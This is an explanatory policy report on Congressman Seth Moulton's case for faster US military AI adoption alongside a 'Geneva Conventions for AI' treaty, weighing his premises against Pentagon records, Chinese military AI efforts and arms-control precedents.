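# Seth Moulton on the US–China military AI race and the case for limits

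## Who Seth Moulton is and what he argues

Seth Moulton is a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts and a former Marine Corps officer. Since 2020 he has argued that the United States should bring artificial intelligence into its armed forces faster than China does and lead the writing of international rules for its use in war. China hawks usually make the first demand and arms-control campaigners the second, but Moulton makes both and thinks each depends on the other. In this report, military AI means any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from sorting intelligence and planning operations to guiding weapons.

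Moulton served four infantry combat tours in Iraq and holds Harvard degrees in physics, business and public administration, according to the short biography in The Cipher Brief's *We Need an AI Geneva Convention, Says Rep. Moulton*, a 30 May 2023 interview. He sits on the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, and at the time of the interview was the senior Democrat on its strategic forces subcommittee, whose work includes nuclear weapons and missile defense. In 2023 the House created a select committee to examine American competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the House China committee), and Moulton was one of its first eleven Democrats, as South China Morning Post's *11 Democrats named to US-China competition panel* shows.

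Moulton was still a member in February 2026, when he called at a hearing for a stronger military deterrent against China and warned that a war over Taiwan "could literally be World War III", according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Ro Khanna Questions Witnesses During Select Committee Hearing* (2026). He lost the Democratic primary for the Senate to the incumbent, Ed Markey, on 1 September 2026 and leaves Congress in January 2027. While he was developing his argument, he could question generals and write provisions into defense bills, but he never ran the programs he wanted to speed up or held the office that would negotiate the treaty he wanted.

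### Autonomous weapons and the rules that already exist

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Moulton often calls these weapons "killer robots". To explain the idea, he starts with a weapon that is one step short of autonomous, the Patriot missile system, which Ukraine uses to shoot down incoming missiles. He told GBH, the Boston public broadcaster, on 25 May 2023 that the Patriot is "mainly autonomous". It finds its targets on its own, and its computers work out how to hit one missile with another, but a human operator still has to push the button. (The Patriot also has an automatic mode, in which the crew can call off a shot but doesn't have to approve it.) Moulton worries about a weapon that needs no operator's approval and is sent forward to attack people instead of missiles.

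Moulton acknowledges that armies have good reason to want robots, since a commander can send one where he would otherwise have to send "a young American". But he worries about how they will be programmed. In the same interview, he imagined Vladimir Putin receiving a robot with a switch that limits civilian casualties when on and lets the robot kill everything in its path when off. He thought Putin would turn the switch off right away. Five days later, he told The Cipher Brief that his two main concerns were AI that kills without a human, "and therefore moral", decision, and AI programmed by its makers to disregard the long-standing conventions of war. These concerns are separate because a person can still use a weapon without regard for civilians, and a fully autonomous weapon could in principle be programmed to avoid harming them.

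American policy on the first of these concerns is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Moulton and his colleagues on the Future of Defense Task Force (2020) wrote that what counts as appropriate is "open to broad interpretation". The directive applies only to the Defense Department, so it puts no limit on China or Russia, and later Pentagon leaders can rewrite it.

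The Geneva Conventions are four 1949 treaties, binding on practically every state, that protect people who are not fighting or can no longer fight: the wounded and sick on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians in enemy hands. A 1977 protocol added detailed rules on attacks. Forces must distinguish fighters from civilians, and they must not attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The United States signed that protocol but never ratified it, although it accepts many of the same rules as customary law. Moulton uses the name "Geneva Conventions" loosely for this whole body of law, which he says works to limit civilian casualties and collateral damage. His "Geneva Conventions for AI" would be an international agreement on the most dangerous military uses of AI. He has publicly described its aims and precedents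 but left the drafting to a debate among "experts around the globe".

### The 2020 task force report

Both halves of the argument first appear together in the report of the Future of Defense Task Force, which had eight members from the House Armed Services Committee, four from each party. Moulton chaired it jointly with Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana. The committee had asked the group to review the country's defense assets and capabilities and identify the reforms the Pentagon would need, according to Brookings' *The Future of Defense Task Force's final report* (2020). The members released their findings on 29 September 2020, after a six-month investigation. They made 55 recommendations, according to the Office of Rep. Seth Moulton's *Moulton and Banks Release Future Defense Task Force Implementation*, on subjects including supply chains, national service and the Arctic. The first recommendation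 was on AI and the second was on a treaty on AI.

The task force's first finding was that China posed the greatest threat to American security and prosperity for the next two or three decades. The members considered Russia the more immediate danger but expected its power to recede. They cited three concerns about China's AI. Beijing had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. It was moving commercial advances into its armed forces under a doctrine called military-civil fusion. It was also a main exporter of surveillance technology, which the members feared would spread repression abroad. They reported a consensus among national security experts that China could overtake the United States in military capability "in as few as five years", or by about 2025.

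Alongside their warnings, the members described the United States and China as rivals in a "complex yet symbiotic partnership" that neither could easily break in the short term. They thought that recognizing shared interests might leave room for diplomacy to avoid a conflict. The proposal for a worldwide treaty makes little sense without that possibility.

On AI itself the task force wrote that whichever nation won the race would hold a "critical, and perhaps insurmountable" military and economic advantage. Its first recommendation took the Manhattan Project, the American crash program to build the atomic bomb, as the model. The country should lead in both inventing and deploying AI. The members noted that the Pentagon had raised its spending and set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (since absorbed into a larger digital office), but they saw "cultural resistance" to wider use, and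 they proposed three measures against it:

- Every major weapons program should evaluate at least one AI or autonomous alternative before it receives funding.
- All new major programs should be "AI-ready" and able to connect to the networks that link the services' commanders and sensors.
- The Pentagon should have wider authority to evaluate technologies that are already mature, so that useful ones reach units sooner and at less risk.

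Other recommendations pursued the same goal through the budget. The task force wanted each service to spend at least one percent of its budget on integrating new technologies, and it wanted Congress to commission studies of which older ships, aircraft and vehicles to retire. It warned that without a change of course, 70 percent of the military's systems would be legacy platforms by the time China's economy became the world's largest, which it thought could happen as early as 2030. It also asked for a buying process that takes more risks and accepts a "less-than-perfect success rate."

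The second recommendation was for the United States to lead in writing and ratifying a global treaty on AI, modeled on the Geneva Conventions, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Democracies would lead its creation, but the stated goal was to bring in all nations, especially those developing and using AI, which has to include China. The treaty would cover civilian as well as military uses, set an international code of ethics and privacy, and allow amendments as the technology changed.

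Those three models differ considerably. The Geneva Conventions govern how armies treat people and mostly do not regulate weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon and provides for inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-armed states and requires every other member to forgo nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could hardly follow all three, and the task force did not choose among them. Its recommendation mentions accountability and transparency but includes no plan for verifying that parties comply.

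The task force members also did not ask for a ban on autonomous weapons. About 25 countries had already called for one by then, and the United States opposed it on the ground that such weapons would strike more accurately and spare civilians. The task force wrote that autonomous weapons might tell combatants from civilians better than soldiers do, but that armies might also use them indiscriminately "on a new and horrific scale". It urged lawmakers to weigh the moral and legal consequences. It also noted, apparently without objection, that the United States was investing broadly in military autonomy because its adversaries were certain to do the same.

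The members presented dominance and restraint as parts of the same goal, rather than as a compromise between two factions. In a single sentence, their first recommendation calls for the United States to win the race "while establishing the standards" for AI's public and private use. They reasoned that AI would change how countries fight whatever anyone decided, so states that respect human rights should lead both in developing it and in setting its rules. *AI race considerations in a report by the U.S. House Committee*, an online commentary, called the language "heavily adversarial" and criticized the lack of any real exploration of ways to avoid a race.

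In March 2022, Moulton and Banks released a second report from the Future of Defense Task Force (2022), on how far the government had carried out the first. By then Moulton had begun to make a more connected argument from the two recommendations.

### The argument in five premises

Moulton has never set that case out in one place, but it can be pieced together from his interviews, speeches and questions as five premises and a conclusion.

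1. **AI will shape who wins wars, so the countries that adopt it early will gain.** "This is the future of warfare", Moulton said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, in 2022, in remarks that appear in DefenseScoop's *HASC lawmaker Seth Moulton urges faster adoption — and more restraint*. He had more in mind than robots. In spring 2023 he told Fox News that AI would one day help individual Marines make decisions, and he asked how to get useful data to small platoons scattered across Pacific islands to deter China. The United States had to work this out, he said, "before our adversaries do".

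2. **The Pentagon is adopting it too slowly.** In May 2023, nearly three years after the task force reported, he told GBH that the Pentagon had done "almost nothing".

3. **Without agreed rules, the United States will restrain its weapons more than China or Russia will, and will lose by it.** Moulton takes it as given that American forces will go on limiting civilian casualties whatever the other side does. China, he said at the Hudson Institute in 2022, does not care about them. In a "free for all", therefore, American weapons would carry more restraints and Chinese weapons would probably be more lethal. He made the same point about Russia to Fox News the next spring. On this view a treaty gives up little that the United States would have used anyway, while it takes something away from its rivals, which is why he calls rules a "national security imperative" as well as an ethical one.

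4. **Rivals can agree on such rules, because they have done so before.** His examples, in the interview of 30 May 2023 with The Cipher Brief, were the agreements that limited the spread of nuclear weapons and the prohibition on blinding lasers, which are fairly easy to build and which armies nonetheless "don't use". He does not expect perfect compliance. Countries have violated the Geneva Conventions too, he told Fox News, "but they've helped a lot".

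5. **A country that has fallen behind lacks the leverage to set the rules.** "It is going to be hard to regulate from behind", Moulton told witnesses at a House China committee hearing on 25 June 2025, according to the transcript from the U.S. Congress (2025), and he added that "we have to win this race".

He concludes that the United States must speed up and negotiate at the same time. The first two premises are reasons for speed, and the next two are reasons to think a treaty is both useful and possible. The fifth connects the two goals by holding that a lead in military AI gives the negotiator bargaining power. Moulton rejects the idea that Washington should win first and talk afterwards. He told Fox News in 2023 that the country would lose a strategic advantage unless it had norms in place "before everybody's AI gets a lot better".

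The treaty Moulton proposes has narrowed over time. In 2020 the task force wanted one agreement covering both civilian and military AI, including privacy. In May 2023 Moulton told GBH that government would never catch up with the technology well enough to regulate all of it, and that he did not want to slow the search for cancer cures. He said Congress should concentrate on the most extreme risks, naming warfare first and disinformation second. At the 2025 hearing he asked only for an agreement with a chance of limiting what adversaries do with AI "at the extremes".

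## The case for faster adoption by the Pentagon

Moulton argues that AI will shape who wins wars and that the Pentagon is adopting it too slowly. He made both points on 22 November 2022 at the Hudson Institute's online event *Exploiting Commercial Innovation to Regain Military Advantage*. According to DefenseScoop, he said that every new weapon should contain AI or be able to add it later, and that because the Pentagon was "clearly not" heading that way, lawmakers were looking for ways to "just force DOD to do this". The 2020 task force had recommended much the same, but without talking about forcing the Pentagon to act.

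Moulton made more specific criticisms six months later, on 25 May 2023. He told GBH that the Pentagon had done "almost nothing" since the 2020 report, and told Politico that the military deletes most of the data its sensors collect and spends half the share of its budget on AI that China does. The complaint about data is well supported, but "almost nothing" is an exaggeration, and the spending comparison is too unreliable to use as evidence.

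### AI pilots and the war in Ukraine

At the Hudson Institute, Moulton cited the AlphaDogfight Trials as evidence that AI wins fights. In this contest, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) concluded in August 2020, eight teams each wrote a program to fly a simulated F-16 fighter. The programs fought one another, and the winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 as he flew the simulator in a virtual-reality headset. Heron's program had learned through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error over an enormous number of simulated fights, with a score to reward good flying.

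The simulation left out most of what makes air combat hard. Each fight was one against one, at close range, with guns only, whereas modern pilots expect to fire missiles at aircraft they can't see, usually alongside other friendly aircraft. The program received its opponent's exact position and speed at every moment, so it was never tested against jamming or bad radar data. It also did well by firing head-on at very short range, which Air Force pilots avoid in training because they might collide.

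In December 2022, weeks after Moulton's talk, AI programs moved from simulation to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing. In September 2023 they flew it in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but never had to take over during the dogfights. This was a real advance, since the programs now had to respect the safety limits that bind human pilots. But when DARPA announced the flights in 2024, it did not disclose who had won. The flights therefore did not establish Moulton's 2022 conclusion, "No matter how you look at it, the AI wins", which had already gone well beyond what a guns-only simulation could show.

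Moulton's other argument, that a computer flies perhaps 90 percent of a commercial flight, is also weak, because an airliner's autopilot follows a planned route, nobody is shooting at it, and two pilots are ready to take over. His complaint that the military still designs too many aircraft around keeping a pilot alive is stronger. The Air Force's first two robotic wingmen, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters, did not fly until 2025, the same year it chose Boeing to build a new crewed fighter.

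His second example was Ukraine. In the 30 May 2023 interview with The Cipher Brief, he said the war had "completely validated" the 2020 report. He argued that the Ukrainians were winning against the odds because they embraced new technology while Russia was "still fighting like it's 1985". Where neither side had embraced it, he said, they were stuck in trenches and artillery duels, and the toll showed why the United States should avoid that kind of war.

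This reading is weak because it treats both outcomes as proof, explaining the successes by innovation and the stalemate by its absence. Later events have also partly undercut it. Ukraine's counteroffensive that summer failed, Russia learned to use drones on a huge scale, and both sides now fight a war of attrition with new technology as well as old. Ukraine does support the task force's advice to buy cheap systems quickly and stop relying on a few expensive ones, but it is weaker evidence about AI. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) found that, as late as August 2026, drones were becoming more autonomous but still needed a great deal of involvement from pilots.

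### How slow the Pentagon was

The Pentagon had done more than "almost nothing" by May 2023. It had opened a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, appointed a head for the office's responsible AI division, and adopted a plan for putting its ethical principles into practice. Its budget request for AI had more than doubled, from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

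The Pentagon had put little AI into regular use. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, made this point on 18 July 2023 to a House subcommittee on which Moulton sat. In the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), Wang complained that the Pentagon had begun no new "pathfinder" project in AI since Project Maven, which it started in 2017 to analyze drone video. He also praised two Pentagon offices for buying technology quickly and wanted the rest of the department to catch up with them. That spring, Moulton had told Fox News that the military's AI programs were "piecemeal".

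Wang's testimony also supports Moulton's point about data. He told the subcommittee that the Pentagon generates more than 22 terabytes a day and that most of it is wasted because crews overwrite the hard drives from ships, aircraft and vehicles or leave them in closets. The loss matters because AI systems learn from examples, and the commercial models of 2023 had trained on essentially no military data. Wang's company prepared data for the Pentagon and stood to gain if the department saved more of it. But the problem was real enough that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still promising in January 2026 to open up the services' separate data stores, as Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported.

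Events soon after Moulton's interviews also supported his case for faster adoption. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had fielded only hundreds by the deadline.

### The spending comparison

Moulton's claim about money is much harder to defend. Within two months, two speakers at the July 2023 hearing gave different figures. Wang said China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said China was spending almost ten times as much as a percentage of its military budget.

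Wang's and Khanna's figures are roughly equivalent. China's official defense budget in 2023 was a little over a quarter of the American one, so ten times the share comes to a bit less than three times the dollars. Wang put the shares at 1 to 2 percent of the budget for China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and 0.1 to 0.2 percent for the Pentagon. If Moulton is right that China devotes only twice the American share, then the United States spends nearly two dollars on military AI for every Chinese dollar. China's true military budget is probably larger than the official one, which would narrow that gap, but Moulton's and Wang's figures would still conflict.

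Wang's numbers probably go back to a 2021 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its researchers used Chinese purchasing records to estimate that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, which they judged to be on the same order as American spending. The estimate can include only contracts that China makes public, and China publishes no total for military AI spending to check it against.

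The American figure in the ratio is also uncertain. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons and is now at the Center for a New American Security, puts AI at about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget, at least five times Wang's figure. Some of the difference reflects growth between 2023 and 2025, but much of it probably comes from whether the estimate covers only software or also the drones that run it. The companies that publicized the Chinese figures were also selling AI to the Pentagon. According to Transformer, Scale AI and Palantir, a maker of military software, invoked the threat from China to push for a bigger AI budget.

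### Letting the services compete

In 2022 Moulton talked of forcing the Pentagon to change, but by May 2023 he doubted that orders from above would work. A draft House bill was meant to speed up the Pentagon's use and governance of AI. He told The Cipher Brief that although the bill was "well intended", top-down regulation "could actually slow us down further". Instead, he had been privately urging the service chiefs to act first.

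The plan was for one service to adopt AI without waiting for the defense secretary's office. If it did well, the others would hurry to avoid falling behind, and the Pentagon's leaders would eventually endorse what already worked. Moulton's model was Force Design 2030, which the Marine Corps commandant, David Berger, launched in 2020. Berger gave up the Corps's tanks and much of its artillery to pay for missiles, drones and small units that could fight from Pacific islands. He did so, Moulton said, without guidance from above, and the other services were now "scrambling to catch up". (Several retired Marine generals thought that Berger had given up proven weapons before the replacements were ready.)

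Moulton conceded that competing services would duplicate work and spend more. The added speed may justify that. A bigger problem is that his remedy fits poorly with his own complaint about data. Berger could reorganize the Marines largely on his own authority, but an AI system for the whole force needs data from every service in a form that the others can use. Wang blamed the waste of data partly on each Pentagon organization handling data in its own way, and he wanted a single central repository. When another member asked whether change could come from the top at all, Wang said it required both orders from above and people at the bottom who understand why they shouldn't wipe a hard drive.

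Moulton did not discuss how competition would affect safety standards. Directive 3000.09 sets minimum standards for autonomous weapons in every service, but much of military AI is software that sorts intelligence or suggests targets and leaves the decision to a person. If each service decides for itself how much testing such software needs, the one that tests least may well field it first and win the competition Moulton wants to start. Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist who testified alongside Wang, argued that common standards need not slow adoption. She told the subcommittee that companies also take a long time to evaluate new tools, and that a standard procedure speeds this up. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thought safeguards mattered but warned that the country would miss its chance if it had to perfect them before starting.

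Later work on adoption better supports Mahmoudian's view. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who interviewed people in the Pentagon, the defense industry and Ukraine's armed forces, concludes that troops' trust in AI systems will determine how widely they use them, so gutting the Pentagon's testing could discourage adoption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* likewise argues that the Pentagon runs impressive pilot projects that never spread, and that a "false dichotomy" between speed and responsible use has made this problem worse.

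### The push of 2026

The Pentagon's leaders have since pushed for faster adoption, but from the top down. On 9 January 2026 the department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, and Hegseth gave a speech on them three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). He wanted an "AI-first" force. The strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) assigned the central AI office to work on foundations for the whole department, starting with seven "Pace-Setting Projects". The department announced that each project has one accountable leader and a tight schedule. One of them, Swarm Forge, does borrow Moulton's idea of competition by having units and companies find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI.

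The reasoning behind the strategy is also close to Moulton's. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) sums up the strategy's premise as the belief that whichever side "learns and fields the fastest wins". At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, senators discussed a sharp proposed increase for autonomous weapons in fiscal year 2027, which The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* puts at $55 billion. That is about thirty times the AI request for 2024, although the two figures cover different things and much of the new money would buy hardware.

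Meanwhile, the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians, according to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*. The department made these cuts centrally, whereas the problem with Moulton's plan would come from rival services, but both could have the same effect on the reliability of new systems.

The department has also used AI in a major war, the 2026 campaign against Iran called Operation Epic Fury. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System. At the time, the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic over limits on the model's use. Maven, which Wang had complained was the only pathfinder project, had become part of how the United States plans air strikes,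 so the criticism that the Pentagon has done almost nothing no longer holds.

Yet Steckler's assessment of the same campaign casts some doubt on Moulton's first premise. He writes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes on Iran but did not lead to strategic success or change how America fights. Most military AI still consists of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. An army can therefore adopt AI quickly, hit many more targets and still not achieve its war aims. This leaves a weaker version of Moulton's premise, that AI gives an advantage in battle, which may or may not decide the war.

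Steckler also finds that the old obstacles remain, including entrenched habits, slow procedures and a weakened industrial base. A war with China would remove many of them, but perhaps too late, because the military would have to rewrite its doctrine and retrain its people while fighting. This is the best argument for Moulton's urgency, and it holds whether or not China is ahead.

### Where China stands

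Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong term for the contest. If AI takes up only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget, he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, the two countries are hardly racing to outspend each other. He says they are in an "adoption competition", and the winner will be the one whose military organizations learn to use the technology. The United States has better chips and more talent but a slow bureaucracy, which may be less of a handicap for an autocracy. His view supports Moulton's second premise, that slow adoption is the American weakness, but not the spending claim. It also implies that a larger budget won't help much if units can't absorb what it buys. The $55 billion proposal came after he spoke, so his point about spending may need revising.

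In 2022 Moulton thought the United States was "starting to find" itself behind. Kitchen told the House Armed Services Committee panel in 2023 that he had had similar fears the year before, but now thought large language models might be moving the advantage back to America, which had a chance to pull ahead if it acted deliberately. The recent evidence mostly indicates that the United States is ahead. In *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), analysts told Defense News that the PLA chooses its projects carefully and does not expect to catch up soon. Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University in Beijing said China's own academic literature is "frank" that the country cannot currently close the overall gap in military AI.

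One Taiwan-based analyst told Defense News that China may have passed the United States in AI for drone swarms. In a January 2026 test by a military institution, shown on Chinese state television, a single soldier supervised about 200 autonomous drones. The test leaves open how the swarm would perform against jamming or live fire. Still, swarms would matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan, so a Chinese lead in them could be important even if China trails in AI overall.

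Sam Bresnick of CSET pointed to another Chinese priority, AI that helps commanders make decisions. PLA leaders especially value it because most of their personnel, unlike their American counterparts, have never fought a war. Bresnick and two colleagues examine the wider effort in CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), and a related CSET study reviewed thousands of requests that the PLA issued to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. These requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but they don't show what its units have received or can use, which matters most in a contest over adoption.

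China can also learn from how the United States and Israel used AI in Iran. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Defense News that he saw no reason why the PLA wouldn't study it and build something similar. The United States also partly depends on China for autonomous drones, an area where China may already lead. Steckler found that mass-producing them would require alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives do not yet exist.

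## The case for international rules, and why he says the United States must lead first

Moulton put his case for rules to three expert witnesses on 25 June 2025, at a hearing on AI held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he began by quoting his May 2023 Boston Globe article. In it, he warned that if America fell short in the AI arms race, "someone else will set the moral guardrails". He also wrote that autonomous weapons might prove the most dangerous ever made because nobody had agreed on guardrails or accountability for them.

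He then told the witnesses that domestic norms were not enough. He was "much less concerned" about whether Americans would follow them, since the AI companies were already doing so on their own. "The concern is China", he said, so the United States had to reach an agreement like the Geneva Conventions. He asked what the agreement's non-negotiable norms should be and how to start.

Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, could not name any. He thought such an agreement was very far off because nobody knew how AI would develop. When Moulton pressed him for a first step, he said the United States should lead its allies and other like-minded countries toward a democratic approach. This would begin with the countries Moulton worries about least, though it might put pressure on China later.

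Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He listed three areas where Washington must know what it wants:

- **Strategic stability.** AI could help invent new missiles or missile defenses and so upset the balance that deters nuclear attack.
- **Lethal autonomy.** Beall cited Directive 3000.09 as an early attempt at rules, and said a world where killer robots are deployed "willy-nilly" would be a nightmare.
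- **Artificial superintelligence.** This is a still theoretical AI far more intelligent than people, which they might be unable to control.

Moulton ran out of time before Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, could answer, so Clark replied in writing that September. Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, proposed one norm, a "human-in-the-loop" for high-risk decisions. To establish it, he recommended stronger controls on exporting advanced chips to China, faster adoption of AI by American security agencies, and a permanent federal center for testing AI models. He argued that the export controls would preserve America's "bargaining position" on norms and that adoption would let the country lead by example. Anthropic stood to gain from both, since the controls hold back its Chinese competitors and the agencies buy its models. All three steps are domestic, and none of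 the witnesses described a text that China might be asked to sign.

### The two limits

Moulton had been more specific two years earlier. In May 2023, he gave The Cipher Brief two concerns that amount to limits: no AI that kills without a human decision, and no AI built to ignore the laws of war. He called this a "quick take" and expected experts to add more.

The limit on ignoring the laws of war would mostly restate existing law. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that international humanitarian law already partly governs all weapons. An army that programmed a robot to kill everyone in its path would break that law today. A treaty could still help by requiring armies to test the software and keep records of its settings.

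A requirement for a human decision would be new, and it would bind the United States too, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every shot. It would also be hard to draft. Russell exempts antimissile systems from the ban he wants on lethal autonomous weapons because they target missiles, not people. But the same system can hit both. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook two allied aircraft for threats and shot them down, killing three airmen.

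Moulton also thinks that using AI on the battlefield can limit civilian casualties, according to Fox News Radio's *Extra*. If an autonomous weapon proved better than soldiers at avoiding civilian deaths, a rule against using it would lead to more of those deaths. The rule would then have to rest on Moulton's other reason, that killing should be a moral decision, which only a person can make.

Members of Congress have since tried to write similar limits into American law. On 17 July 2026 Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. Because of the "or", oversight alone could satisfy the requirement, even if no person approved each attack. A Senate bill would bar the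 Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), published by Senator Slotkin's office. Neither bill would address what China does, which is Moulton's main concern.

### Why unequal restraint makes rules a military interest

In a February 2019 speech, before the task force existed, Moulton said that authoritarian governments have an "inherent advantage" in developing AI weapons and that arms control, done well, gives the United States a strategic advantage. Brookings summarized the speech in *Rep. Seth Moulton on geopolitical threats, defense spending, lessons learned, and more*.

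To illustrate his reasoning, suppose two armies have the same attack drone, but only one requires an operator to approve each strike. If the enemy jams the radio link, that army's drone is useless while the other's keeps attacking. A rule requiring approval would remove that disadvantage if both armies obeyed it, and the army that would have waited for approval anyway gives up little by accepting it.

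Moulton's reasoning is less convincing for AI that ignores civilians. He tends to treat "more lethal" as if it meant "more effective", but a weapon that does not distinguish soldiers from bystanders wastes ammunition and may hit its own side. He had Russia's destruction of Ukrainian cities in mind, and killing civilians can serve a strategy of terror, but it is seldom an efficient way to defeat an army.

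He also assumes that China would show less restraint than the United States. In 2022 remarks reported by DefenseScoop, he said both that China does not care about civilian casualties and that the Chinese don't care "as much as we do" about collateral damage. The second claim is easier to defend and is enough to support his argument.

China's formal commitments don't support even the milder version. China joined the 1977 protocol on protecting civilians in 1983, while the United States has never ratified it. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, China called for safety and human control in military AI in a position paper presented at the UN, and said national uses should serve humanity's shared interests. But those statements are general, and the Belfer study group found that China had not formally adopted principles of its own like the five the Pentagon adopted in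 2020.

China's more specific proposals have been narrower than they sound. In 2018 it said it favored a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop after launch and that kill indiscriminately. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would have given up almost nothing under the ban.

Mahnken told the committee that the PLA treats war as a science with a perfect answer, and he worried that it might therefore "let the algorithms do the deciding". He also suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about AI's risks, but he was probably wrong. When CSET's Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in 2024, he found defense experts worrying about whether military AI was trustworthy enough to use.

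No one knows what the PLA would do, because it has not fought a major war since 1979. Moulton has much better evidence about Russia, whose conduct in Ukraine is documented.

He also assumes that the United States will stay restrained. In 2023 he told Fox News that he trusted America not to let AI make military decisions on its own, but that is harder to trust now. A March 2026 Philadelphia Inquirer editorial, *The ‘secretary of war’ and a tech CEO shouldn’t be the only*, objected that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had demanded that companies work with the military "without guardrails". The Pentagon held that it should be able to use AI for any lawful purpose and that suppliers should not add limits of their own. As the United States loosens its restraints, a treaty would do less to correct an imbalance with China and would require the United States to give up more. This is true even though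 the Pentagon's position and its cuts to work on civilian harm do not make the United States less careful with its weapons than China.

### Why China might sign

If America would give up little under a treaty while its rivals would lose something, the rivals have a good reason to refuse it. Moulton answered in an interview with Politico that "everybody fundamentally recognizes the risk". He added that the Cold War had produced many nuclear agreements despite the tension (Berg and Chatterjee, 2023, *AI vs. Nukes*). He thinks even an imperfect treaty would help.

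This is a good answer for weapons that endanger the country that owns them. The Chinese Communist Party insists on controlling its army and has no obvious wish for machines that could start or widen a war by themselves. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, similarly said in November 2026 that Beijing doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking its systems "any more than we do". *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) quotes him calling for lasting talks. At the 2025 hearing, Beall had proposed a narrower dialogue on guardrails for superintelligence, if dangerous systems appeared imminent and the two sides could find a way to verify what they agreed.

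The answer is much weaker for AI that disregards civilians, because the victims would be on the other side. States often accept such rules to protect their own people from the same treatment. But Moulton says American forces will go on sparing civilians whatever China does. That assumption makes the treaty attractive to Washington, but if Beijing believes it too, China has less reason to sign because it would gain little additional protection. Concern about its reputation, other armies or a less scrupulous American government might still persuade China, but Moulton has not made these arguments.

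### What made earlier agreements work

Moulton's favorite precedent is nuclear arms control. He told The Cipher Brief that the world united to limit nuclear weapons "shortly after" their discovery, and that the agreements had prevented the weapons' use. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, when five countries already had nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation probably did at least as much as any treaty to prevent their use. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

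Still, the agreements did slow the spread of the bomb and cap the largest arsenals, because weapons and nuclear materials could be counted. Satellites could detect missile silos, and inspectors could account for uranium and plutonium. Mahnken told the House committee that nuclear export controls worked because they covered a "very well-defined" set of technologies held by a very small group of people, but he noted that North Korea and Iran had still reached or passed the nuclear threshold. AI, by contrast, is general-purpose software that companies and researchers all over the world already have. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium, but less advanced chips are enough to guide a drone.

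The ban on blinding lasers is a closer match, because it concerns a weapon that was cheap and nearly ready. In 1995 a Chinese company was marketing one and the United States was developing its own. That October, states adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and the United States, China and Russia all later joined. Moulton is right that armies have largely avoided these weapons, although the protocol has no inspections.

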